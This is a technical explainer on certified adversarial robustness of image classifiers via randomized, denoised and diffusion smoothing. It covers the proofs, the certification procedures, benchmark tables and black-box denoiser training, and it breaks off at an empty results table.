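# Denoised smoothing and diffusion smoothing: certified robustness for pretrained classifiers, and how it compares with methods built for vision-language models

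## Randomized smoothing and why pretrained classifiers need help with noise

Denoised smoothing makes an image classifier provably resistant to small changes in its input without retraining it. Diffusion smoothing is the version that uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, as the denoiser. Both rest on randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image, each with its own random noise, and takes a majority vote. A proof guarantees that no sufficiently small change to the image can alter the result. But this guarantee is of little use unless the classifier can still recognise the noisy copies, and classifiers trained in the ordinary way mostly can't. One solution is to put a denoiser in front of the classifier. Vision-language models, which relate images to text, have parts that make other solutions possible.

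### Adversarial examples and proofs against them

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with correct label $y$, and a perturbation $a$, the attack succeeds if $f(x+a) \neq y$ even though $x+a$ looks the same as $x$ to a person.

"Slightly" needs a measure. The usual one in this literature is the $\ell_2$ norm, the Euclidean length of $a$: square the change to every pixel value, add up the squares, take the root. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give a sense of scale for pixel values between 0 and 1. An $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 grey levels, or 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8. Half that budget is often enough to push an undefended modern classifier close to 0% accuracy, as Carlini, Tramèr and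 colleagues (2022) note in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*

An empirical defence is one that has withstood the attacks tried on it. The best known is adversarial training, which generates attacked images during training and adds them to the training set. But surviving an attack shows only that that attack failed, and stronger attacks later broke many empirical defences, including several that tried to remove the adversarial perturbation from the image before classifying it. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) recount this history in *Denoised Smoothing* because their own method looks superficially similar.

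A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the answer, whatever algorithm the attacker used to look for one. Some certified defences analyse the network itself, layer by layer. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues could still write that none of these had coped with ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. That has changed, though a gap remains: Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, list a 2023 verification method at 35.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet for a radius of 0.14, against 56.1% for randomized smoothing. (The two figures come from different architectures, so the comparison is rough.)

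### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Lecuyer and colleagues proposed noise as a provable defence in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), using a bound from privacy theory. Cohen and colleagues then found the best possible bound for Gaussian noise, and nearly all later work builds on it.

Start from any classifier $f$, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to give when Gaussian noise hits the input:

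$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}[f(x+\delta) = c], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value. The noise is much larger than the attacks it guards against. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise at $\sigma = 0.5$ has a typical $\ell_2$ length of about 194, while the attack perturbations have a length of around 1.

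Now suppose that $f$ gives the top class with probability $p_A$ under the noise, and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. Then $g$ returns the same class for every perturbed input $x + a$, as long as the length of $a$ is below the certified radius:

$$R = \sigma \cdot \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)}{2}$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations: 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes about 1.28, 0.999 becomes about 3.09. In practice people rarely estimate $p_B$ separately. They assume the worst, that all the remaining probability belongs to one rival, and set $p_B = 1 - p_A$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(1-p) = -\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the formula shrinks to its common form:

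$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

Cohen and colleagues prove this by considering the worst case, so they need to know almost nothing about the network. For a fixed perturbation $a$, the noisy copies of $x$ form a Gaussian cloud around $x$, and the noisy copies of $x+a$ form a cloud of the same width around $x+a$. The two clouds overlap heavily. The proof assumes only that $f$ assigns the top class to a share $p_A$ of the first cloud. Among all functions with that property, it looks for the one that assigns the top class to the smallest share of the second cloud.

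This is the question that the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis testing, settles. To do the most damage, the function should spend its share $p_A$ on the points that are common in the first cloud and rare in the second. The ratio of the two densities at a point $z$ is an exponential function of $a^\top z$, so it depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of the attack. The worst possible $f$ is therefore a flat cut through space at right angles to $a$, with the top class on the near side. Its share of the second cloud is easy to compute:

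$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|a\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

As long as this stays above one half, the top class still wins the vote, and solving for $\|a\|_2$ gives $R = \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For example, with $p_A = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, an attack of length 0.5 can lower the top class's share from 90% to no less than 61%, and forcing a tie takes a length of at least 0.64.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight, meaning that for any perturbation longer than $R$, some base classifier with the same $p_A$ and $p_B$ gives a different smoothed answer. A better certificate would need more information about $f$ than its vote shares. The true safe distance for a particular network may well be larger than $R$ (they construct a case in which it is infinite and the certified radius is close to zero), so a failure to certify is not evidence that an attack would succeed.

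### What the proof requires

The theorem makes no assumptions about $f$, which can be a network of any architecture, a commercial service behind an interface, or a chain of several models, and can even be random. The theorem therefore also applies when $f$ is a denoiser followed by a classifier.

The theorem requires $f$ and the noise distribution to be the same at the clean input and at the attacked one. The simplest way to guarantee this is to fix both before seeing any input. The condition is easy to break by accident, because there are good reasons to use different amounts of noise for different images. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, showed that several methods that vary the noise in this way had no valid certificate. If the noise level differs between $x$ and $x+a$, the two noise clouds have different widths,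 the worst-case decision boundary is a sphere rather than a plane, and the formula for $R$ no longer applies. Their corrected certificate allows $\sigma$ to vary very little. For an image from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes, with $p_A = 0.999$, a constant $\sigma$ of 0.5 certifies a radius above 1. With a variable $\sigma$, the same radius cannot be certified if any point within that distance uses a noise level below 0.953 times the level at the image, and in practice the levels have to be closer still. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that the original certificate still holds if $\sigma$ varies between regions but stays constant within each certified one.

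The same reasoning applies to the function. A method that adjusts a model's weights or prompts to the input it has just received may end up with one function at $x$ and a different one at $x+a$, and then the theorem has no single $f$ to work with. (Adjusting the model separately for each noisy copy, from that copy alone, is harmless. The adjustment is then part of a fixed rule that maps a noisy image to a class.)

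### Certification by sampling

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the certificate rests on counting votes. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues has four steps:

1. Draw a small number of noisy copies (they used 100), classify them, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Draw a fresh and much larger set of $N$ noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
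3. Convert the count into a lower confidence bound on $p_A$ that exceeds the true value with probability at most $\alpha$. The standard choice is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is exact for counts of this type.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, with the bound in place of $p_A$. Otherwise abstain.

The fresh draw in step 2 matters because the votes that picked the winner tend to overstate its share.

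With $\sigma = 0.5$, $N = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, if the candidate gets 9,000 votes, the lower bound on $p_A$ is about 0.890 rather than 0.9, and the certified radius is about 0.61. If all 10,000 votes agree, the bound is $\alpha^{1/N} \approx 0.99931$ and the radius is about 1.60. This is the largest radius the procedure can certify at these settings, even for a classifier that is right on every possible noisy image.

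More votes raise the ceiling slowly. A tenfold increase to 100,000 unanimous votes raises it from 1.60 to about 1.91. For the image with a 90% share, the same increase raises the radius from 0.61 to 0.63. The ceiling is proportional to $\sigma$, so adding more noise is the effective way to certify large radii, provided that the classifier remains accurate on the noisier images.

The guarantee is now statistical. For each input, the procedure has a probability of at most $\alpha$, over the random draws, of returning a radius within which $g$ is not constant. The attacker may know everything about the defence, including the network's weights, except the noise, which the defender draws afresh for every query. In use, as Zargarbashi and colleagues describe it, the defender certifies whatever input arrives, attacked or not. If the certified radius is larger than the distance the attacker could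 have moved the input, the clean original would have received the same label.

Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least $r$. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on unattacked images, which equals certified accuracy at $r = 0$. Cohen and colleagues measured both on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network and $N = 100{,}000$. The table gives their results in percent, and the last column adds the largest radius that can be certified given $\sigma$, $N$ and $\alpha = 0.001$.

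| Noise level σ | Clean (r = 0) | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | Ceiling on the radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 8 | 1.91 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 14 | 3.81 |

The zeros in the first two rows come from the ceiling on the certifiable radius, not from a weakness in the network. Raising the noise level allows larger certified radii but lowers clean accuracy, because the classifier misses images it could otherwise have recognised. The pattern is the same on ImageNet, where clean accuracy was 67%, 57% and 44% at noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. With the best noise level chosen for each radius, certified accuracy there was 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Certifying a single ImageNet image took 110 seconds on one graphics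 card.

### Why ordinary training is not enough

Cohen and colleagues trained all the networks in the table specifically for smoothing. An off-the-shelf classifier does far worse. In 150,000 dimensions, Gaussian noise puts almost every noisy copy at about the same large distance from the original image, in a region where the training data had no images. A classifier trained only on clean photographs has not learned to classify such copies. Its predictions scatter across classes or concentrate on a wrong one, so $p_A$ for the right class is small, and the certified radius is small or does not exist.

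Salman and colleagues applied randomized smoothing directly to a standard ResNet-50, a common image network, on ImageNet. After smoothing, it had 12% clean accuracy and 4% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. A ResNet-50 trained on noisy images reached 70% clean accuracy and 52% certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the standard network's clean accuracy after smoothing was about 10%, the level expected from random guessing.

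The older remedy is to train the base classifier on noisy images, adding Gaussian noise at level $\sigma$ to the image at each training step and keeping the label. Lecuyer and colleagues already trained this way, and Cohen and colleagues offered a justification. The goal is to maximise the log-probability that $f$ classifies the noisy image correctly, and minimising the usual cross-entropy loss on noisy images maximises a lower bound on a smooth approximation to it. Later methods improved on this, for example by adding adversarial attacks on the smoothed classifier during training. According to the comparison by Carlini and colleagues, the best of them certified 57% of ImageNet at radius 0.5 by 2022, up from the original 49%.

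Retraining works, but each noise level needs its own network, because Cohen and colleagues found lower certified accuracy whenever the training noise differed from the smoothing noise. Too little training noise seemed to hurt more than too much. Their ImageNet runs took about three days on four graphics cards, which is tolerable for a ResNet-50 but much less so for a model that costs thousands of times as much to train. Someone who uses a classifier through a commercial interface can't retrain it. A good enough denoiser would avoid these problems by turning the noisy copies back into something like clean photographs.

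### How a CLIP-type model classifies

Most vision-language models in this literature are similar to CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which map images and texts into one shared vector space. Training on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet pulled the vectors of matching pairs together and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart. To classify an image, one writes a prompt for each class, such as "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder turns these prompts into vectors $w_1, \dots, w_K$. The image encoder turns the image into a vector $u$. The model then compares $u$ with each $w_i$ by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors), divides by a temperature $\tau$ learned in training, and applies a softmax to turn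 the scores into probabilities: $p(i) = \exp(\cos(u, w_i)/\tau) \,/\, \sum_j \exp(\cos(u, w_j)/\tau)$. The class vectors don't depend on the image, so one needs to compute them only once. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. The template above raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over bare class names, and averaging the vectors of 80 different templates added another 3.5. With its prompts fixed, CLIP is a base classifier $f$ to which the smoothing theorem applies, but it wasn't trained on Gaussian noise, since random cropping was the only change that Radford and colleagues made to the training images.

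## A denoiser trained for a frozen classifier: denoised smoothing

Salman and colleagues designed denoised smoothing for people who can't train a classifier themselves, such as customers of a commercial image-recognition service. Their first version of the paper bore the title *Black-box Smoothing* (2020). Each noisy copy of the image passes through the denoiser $D$, then through the unchanged classifier $f$, and then counts as one vote:

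$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}[f(D(x+\delta)) = c], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The base classifier is $f \circ D$ (first $D$, then $f$), and the certified radius is still $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, where $p_A$ is the probability that $f$ gives the top class to a noisy copy of the image after denoising. The certificate covers the whole procedure of adding noise, denoising, classifying and voting. It does not cover $f$ alone, which is as vulnerable to attacked images as before.

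The certificate is valid however bad the denoiser is. A poor denoiser lowers $p_A$, which shrinks the certified radius or makes the procedure abstain.

### Removing the noise instead of the attack

Some earlier defences trained a denoiser to remove adversarial perturbations from images. An attacker who knows the denoiser can treat it and the classifier as one network, follow the combined network's gradients, and find a new perturbation that survives the denoising. A denoiser trained on earlier attacks won't necessarily stop this new one.

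In denoised smoothing, $D$ only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added and whose distribution the defender knows exactly. $D$ does not have to remove the adversarial perturbation, because the theorem already limits how far that perturbation can shift the vote. The theorem also covers attacks aimed at the denoiser, since $D$ is part of the base classifier. Training $D$ is therefore a standard image processing problem, recovering clean images from noisy copies, and adding noise to clean images provides an endless supply of training examples.

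### Three training objectives

The usual way to train a denoiser is to minimise the mean squared error (MSE) between its output and the clean image:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert D(x_i+\delta) - x_i \rVert_2^2$$

The expectation is over the training images $x_i$ and the noise $\delta$. This objective doesn't require access to the classifier, so one denoiser can work with any number of classifiers. But it measures pixel error, while the certificate depends on whether $f$ recognises the denoised image. The denoiser that minimises squared error outputs an average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. This average is blurry wherever the noise has hidden fine detail, which the classifier may need.

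The second objective, which Salman and colleagues call the stability objective, trains for recognition directly:

$$L_{\text{Stab}} = \mathbb{E}\,\ell_{\text{CE}}\big(F(D(x_i+\delta)),\, f(x_i)\big)$$

$F$ is the same classifier as $f$, but it returns a probability for every class instead of a single label. The cross-entropy loss $\ell_{\text{CE}}$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that $F$ assigns to $f(x_i)$, the classifier's label for the clean image. Training backpropagates gradients through $F$ but updates only the denoiser. The images need no human labels because the targets are the classifier's predictions, but if $f$ misclassifies a clean image, the denoiser learns to preserve that mistake.

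The third option, Stab+MSE, trains the denoiser with squared error first and then fine-tunes it with the stability objective. At a noise level of 1.0, the fine-tuned denoiser added strange artefacts to a photograph of an elephant, which the MSE denoiser did not. It still gave higher certified accuracy, so a denoiser whose images look better to a person does not necessarily give higher certified accuracy.

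### Training without seeing the classifier

The stability objective needs the gradients of $F$, which are available only in the white-box setting, where the defender can read the classifier's weights. "White-box" here describes the defender's knowledge, not the attacker's. In the black-box setting, the defender can only submit images and see the classifier's outputs.

*Black-box Smoothing* trains the denoiser against surrogates, other pretrained classifiers that the defender can fully access, and then attaches it to the hidden classifier. This works to the extent that different classifiers rely on similar image features. For CIFAR-10, the surrogates for a ResNet-110 were 14 ordinary classifiers. For ImageNet, ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers served as surrogates for one another, one at a time, and the choice of surrogate made little difference. These classifiers are similar in design and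 were trained on the same data, which makes the transfer easier than it would be for a classifier of unknown design.

### Certified accuracy

Both experiments used existing denoising networks, mainly DnCNN and MemNet, two convolutional designs from 2017. Salman and colleagues report these certified accuracies (in percent) for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Each column heading is a radius.

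| Dataset and method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no denoiser | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, black-box | 45 | 20 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, white-box | 56 | 41 | 28 | 19 | 16 | 13 |
| ImageNet, no denoiser | 32 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet, black-box | 48 | 31 | 19 | 12 | 7 | 4 |
| ImageNet, white-box | 50 | 33 | 20 | 14 | 11 | 6 |

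Classifiers trained on noisy images certified 59% of CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25 and 52% of ImageNet at radius 0.5. The white-box denoiser comes within three points of retraining on CIFAR-10. The public code of Salman and colleagues certifies 500 CIFAR-10 test images, so each CIFAR-10 percentage has a standard error of about two points, and the difference could be due to chance.

The stability objective alone performed best on CIFAR-10, in both the white-box and black-box settings. On ImageNet, Stab+MSE beat plain MSE in both settings. *Black-box Smoothing* did not test the stability objective alone on ImageNet because it would have taken too much compute, so whether it would have beaten Stab+MSE is unknown. On CIFAR-10, one surrogate was enough for Stab+MSE, while training from scratch on the stability objective needed more. A plausible reason is that a denoiser trained only for stability can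 learn to produce images that only its own surrogate classifies correctly, and the initial MSE training keeps its output closer to real photographs.

*Black-box Smoothing* concludes that white-box denoisers do almost as well as retraining. This also holds at larger radii on CIFAR-10, but not on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues certified 43% at radius 0.5 and 22% at radius 1.0 with the same architecture trained on noise, while the white-box denoiser certified 41% and 19%. On ImageNet at radius 1.0, their noise-trained ResNet-50 certified 37% and the white-box denoiser 14%, a wider gap than at radius 0.5. The noise needed for larger radii destroys detail that the denoiser then has to estimate. The weaker training objective on ImageNet may also explain part of the gap.

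The difference between the two datasets reverses in the black-box setting. Hiding the classifier lowered certified accuracy by only two points on ImageNet at radius 0.5, but halved it on CIFAR-10, from 41% to 20%. The small loss on ImageNet partly reflects the already modest white-box result there.

### What the training costs

Like classifiers trained on noise, the denoisers depend on the noise level, and Salman and colleagues trained a separate one for each $\sigma$.

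Training a denoiser on CIFAR-10 takes little compute. *Black-box Smoothing* reports 47 minutes on one graphics card to train a DnCNN with squared error, another 19 minutes to fine-tune it on the stability objective, and just under 10 hours to train on that objective from scratch. On ImageNet, squared-error training took about 9 hours on four cards, and fine-tuning against a ResNet-50 took another 42. The total of 51 hours is not much less than the three days Cohen and colleagues spent training a whole ResNet-50 on noise. At the measured speed, training on ImageNet with the stability objective for 600 passes, as on CIFAR-10, would have taken around seven weeks.

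So for a classifier of this size, the method saves only a modest amount of computation. It is worthwhile when the classifier takes much more computation to train, when one denoiser serves several classifiers, or when the defender cannot access the weights. The defender also needs many images similar to those the classifier handles, though they need not be labelled. *DE-CROP* (2022) addresses settings where only a little of the training data is available. It uses the few available images to generate extra ones, some near the classifier's decision boundaries and some by interpolation, so that the denoiser trains on more varied features.

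Salman and colleagues expected that better denoisers than theirs would improve the results. Carlini and colleagues later confirmed this with a diffusion model. Recent work such as *Dual Randomized Smoothing* still builds its base classifiers by putting a denoiser in front of a classifier.

### Tests on commercial image services

Anyone who uses a commercial classification service is in the black-box setting, and *Black-box Smoothing* includes a test on four such services: Microsoft's Azure Computer Vision, Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition and Clarifai. The defender adds the noise and runs the denoiser on their own computer, so the service receives only denoised images. Each service returns a list of labels with confidence scores, and the experiment took the label with the highest score as the service's answer. This rule reduces the certified radius when the top label switches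 between two acceptable labels for the same object, because the vote counts them as different answers.

The test used 100 random ImageNet validation images at a noise level of 0.25. Microsoft's published code for the test sends 120 queries per image, 20 to pick the candidate label and 100 to certify it. The code also clips the noisy pixel values to between 0 and 1 before denoising. The proof still holds because the clipping is another fixed step in the base classifier.

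On all four services, both the MSE denoiser and the Stab+MSE denoiser gave higher certified accuracy than smoothing without a denoiser. Stab+MSE was generally the best, even though it was trained using only ResNet surrogates and nothing from the services. This is better evidence for surrogate training than the ImageNet results, because the services' models are unknown and were probably quite different from the surrogates. The comparison slightly favours Stab+MSE because its curve shows the best of three denoisers, one for each surrogate, and with only 100 images some of that advantage may be luck.

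The budget allowed only 100 certification queries per image, which severely restricts the certified radius. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, even a unanimous vote of 100 copies certifies a radius of only about 0.375. A thousand unanimous votes would raise the maximum to about 0.62, and 10,000 to 0.80. Small samples also lead to more abstentions, because a label needs at least 66 of 100 votes to be certified but only about 52% of 10,000. However, casting 10,000 votes for each of 100 images would take a million paid queries per service and denoiser.

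The provider of a commercial service can replace its model at any time without telling anyone, and a certificate computed before the update does not cover votes cast after it. *Black-box Smoothing* suggests that providers could add a denoiser to their own services and offer a robust version, which would also let them control the updates.

### Training a denoiser from queries alone

A defender using a surrogate must know roughly what kind of model they are defending. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022) argue in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?* that defenders often lack this knowledge, for example when someone without medical expertise needs a surrogate for a medical system. They instead use zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates a function's gradients from its outputs alone.

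The defender owns the denoiser and can compute its gradients exactly. The only missing piece is how the loss $\ell$ changes when the denoised image $z$ changes. To estimate it, one nudges $z$ by a small step $\mu$ in $q$ random directions $u_i$ of unit length and observes what happens to the loss:

$$\hat{\nabla}\ell(z) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{d}{\mu}\big(\ell(z+\mu u_i) - \ell(z)\big)\,u_i$$

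Here $d$ is the number of values in $z$, 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. The variance of the estimate is proportional to $d/q$, so the estimate is still very noisy with a few hundred queries. Nudging every coordinate once gives a much better estimate but takes $d$ queries per image at each training step.

The method failed when applied directly to denoised smoothing. With 192 random directions, the denoiser certified 5% of CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, compared with 30% for a denoiser trained with true gradients. Zhang and colleagues then inserted an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder network that compresses an image and a decoder network that reconstructs it. The encoder reduces the denoised image to 192 numbers, and the decoder becomes part of the black box, which then has 192 inputs instead of 3,072. This makes 192 queries enough to nudge each input once. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results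 in percent.

| Method | Clean | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noise | 76.4 | 60.6 | 41.2 | 21.1 |
| Denoiser, true gradients | 71.8 | 51.7 | 30.2 | 11.9 |
| Denoiser, queries only | 44.8 | 19.2 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| Denoiser and autoencoder, true gradients | 76.0 | 59.1 | 38.5 | 18.2 |
| Denoiser and autoencoder, queries only | 72.2 | 54.9 | 35.5 | 16.4 |

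(The paper gives the noise variance as 0.25, which would make $\sigma$ 0.5. But the first row closely matches what Cohen and colleagues measured at $\sigma = 0.25$, so that is probably the noise level behind the table.)

With the autoencoder, training from queries beats the plain denoiser trained with true gradients. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder, which acts as an extra smoothing step. The fourth row supports their explanation, because true gradients give better results than queries when both versions have an autoencoder. The result at radius 0.25 is ten points above the 45% that Salman and colleagues reached with surrogates, although the two papers differ in their training set-ups.

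This method needs many queries to the classifier. One pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes nearly ten million, and training ran for 600 passes, for a total of almost six billion. That is feasible for a model running on hardware the defender can use freely, but not for a service that charges by the query. Each pass also took 29 minutes instead of one. The classifier must return probabilities, because a label alone usually doesn't change when the input changes slightly, which leaves no difference to measure.

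Compression also loses information, and the loss grows with image size. On STL-10, a benchmark of 96 × 96 pixel images, the query-trained system had a clean accuracy of 46%, against 53% for a plain denoiser with true gradients, though it still certified more images at radius 0.5 (27% against 22%). Verma, Subramanyam and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser*, argue that the denoiser fails to preserve spatial detail in larger images. They replace it with a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image and then enlarges it, with direct connections that carry fine detail across. They train it so that the denoised image gets the same label as the clean image, similar classifier outputs, and a similar overall distribution of features. They report improvements over the earlier methods of 35% without an autoencoder and 9% with one on CIFAR-10, and of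 21% and 24% respectively on STL-10. *DeepZero* (2023), a method for training larger networks from function values alone, also drops the autoencoder. It starts from a denoiser pretrained in the ordinary way and fine-tunes it through queries for 20 passes.

### Rejecting badly denoised copies

The classifier does little better than guess on some denoised copies, and their votes dilute the majority. *Denoised Smoothing with Sample Rejection for Robustifying Pretrained Classifiers* (Sheikholeslami, Lin and colleagues, 2022) added a trained rejector that discards such copies before the vote. The smoothed classifier still returns a label for the image. On CIFAR-10, rejection considerably improved clean accuracy without lowering robustness, especially at medium and high noise levels, where denoising is hardest.

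Rejecting copies makes the radius difficult to compute. Suppose that at $\sigma = 0.5$ the right class gets 70% of the votes and a single rival gets 30%, which certifies a radius of 0.26. A rejector then discards a fifth of all copies, most of them wrong, leaving 68% of the original copies for the right class and 12% for the rival. The right class now has 85% of the remaining copies, for which the usual formula would give a radius of 0.52. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show why this step is wrong in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*. The theorem limits how fast the probability of a fixed event can change as the image moves. The share among the remaining copies is a ratio of two such probabilities, and its denominator, the probability that a copy is kept, also changes with the image.

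In their counterexample, the input is a single number and $\sigma = 1$. The filter keeps a noisy copy only if the classifier is more than 90% confident, which here means the copy lies below −1 or above 1. At the input −0.1, the top label has 57.6% of the surviving votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at 0, only 0.1 away. Khilji and colleagues prove that no formula based only on the noise level and the labels' shares of the surviving votes can work for every filter. For any such share below 100%, some filter puts the decision boundary arbitrarily close to the input. They also verified label changes inside wrongly computed radii for a published confidence filter.

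The remedy is to count the rejected copies in the total and use the two-class formula from Cohen and colleagues, which requires no extra queries. Here $p_A$ is the probability that a copy survives and gets the top label, and $p_B$ is the same probability for the strongest rival. In the example where a fifth of the copies are discarded, these are 0.68 and 0.12, which give a valid radius of 0.41. This is less than the false 0.52 but well above the 0.26 without a rejector. Sheikholeslami and colleagues had already certified their system in a similar way, by treating rejection as a separate output and bounding the rivals by the remaining probability.

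## An off-the-shelf diffusion model as the denoiser

In denoised smoothing, the defender has to train a separate denoiser for each noise level. Diffusion models make this unnecessary because their developers have already trained them to remove Gaussian noise at every level. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues put a public diffusion model in front of a public classifier, without changing either, and certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5. The previous record was 57%.

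### What a diffusion model learns

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in many small steps. To train it, the developers take a clean image $x$, with pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, pick a timestep $t$ at random, and mix the image with noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

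The number $\alpha_t$ depends only on the timestep. It falls from almost 1 at the first timestep to almost 0 at the last, so $x_t$ ranges from a nearly clean image to nearly pure noise. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to recover $x$.

In practice most diffusion models predict the noise $\varepsilon$ instead of the image. The two are equivalent, because anyone who knows $x_t$ and $\varepsilon$ can solve the equation above for $x$. Writing $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ for the network's prediction, the estimate of the clean image is

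$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

A generator computes this estimate at every step on the way from noise to image. Smoothing needs it only once per noisy copy.

### Matching the two kinds of noise

Randomized smoothing adds noise to an image and leaves the image itself at full strength, while a diffusion model expects an image that has shrunk by the factor $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$. Multiplying the noisy copy $x + \delta$ by that factor closes the gap:

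$$\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,(x+\delta) = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,\delta$$

The first term is now what the network expects. The second term is Gaussian noise with variance $\alpha_t\sigma^2$, and the network expects variance $1-\alpha_t$. Setting the two equal gives

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}$$

The ratio $(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t$ rises steadily with $t$, so a simple search finds the timestep for any $\sigma$. Timesteps are whole numbers, so the match is slightly inexact. This may lower accuracy a little but does not affect the certificate.

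Papers on smoothing give $\sigma$ and the certified radius for pixel values between 0 and 1, but the network uses values between −1 and 1. Converting to the network's scale doubles every difference between pixel values, including the noise. A noise level of 0.5 therefore becomes 1.0, and $\alpha_t = 1/(1+1) = 0.5$. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes the doubling in its formula, $(2\sigma)^2 = (1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t$. For the other two common noise levels, 0.25 and 1.0, this gives $\alpha_t = 0.8$ and $\alpha_t = 0.2$.

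The radius must then be halved to convert it from the network's scale back to the usual one. If 90% of the noisy copies get the top label, the radius is $1.0 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$ on the network's scale and 0.64 on the usual scale, which matches $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ with $\sigma = 0.5$. Without the halving, the claimed radius would be twice the correct one.

### One vote, step by step

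The whole method takes fewer than 15 lines of code. Each vote has four steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise at level $\sigma$ to the image.
2. Convert the noisy copy to the network's pixel scale and multiply it by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$.
3. Call the diffusion model once, at the matching timestep, and compute $\hat{x}$.
4. Classify $\hat{x}$ with the unchanged classifier.

The defender repeats this thousands of times and computes the radius from the votes as before. Steps 2 to 4 make up the base classifier.

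Step 3 is simpler than it looks. Dividing $x_t$ by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ undoes the multiplication in step 2, and $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ equals $\sigma$ on the network's scale, so

$$\hat{x} = (x+\delta) - \sigma\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$$

The network estimates the noise, and the procedure subtracts it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that the result is close to the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy copy, if the network's training loss at that timestep is small. That average is also the ideal output of a denoiser trained to minimize mean squared error (MSE).

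### The record of 2022

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model with 552 million parameters that takes no class label as input. The classifier was BEiT-Large, which has 305 million parameters and classifies 88.6% of clean ImageNet images correctly. They certified 1,000 random test images with 10,000 noisy copies each, at noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.

The table gives certified accuracy in percent, using the best noise level for each radius. The second row lists the highest earlier result in each column, so it combines results from several methods, all of which train a classifier specially for smoothing.

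| Method | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
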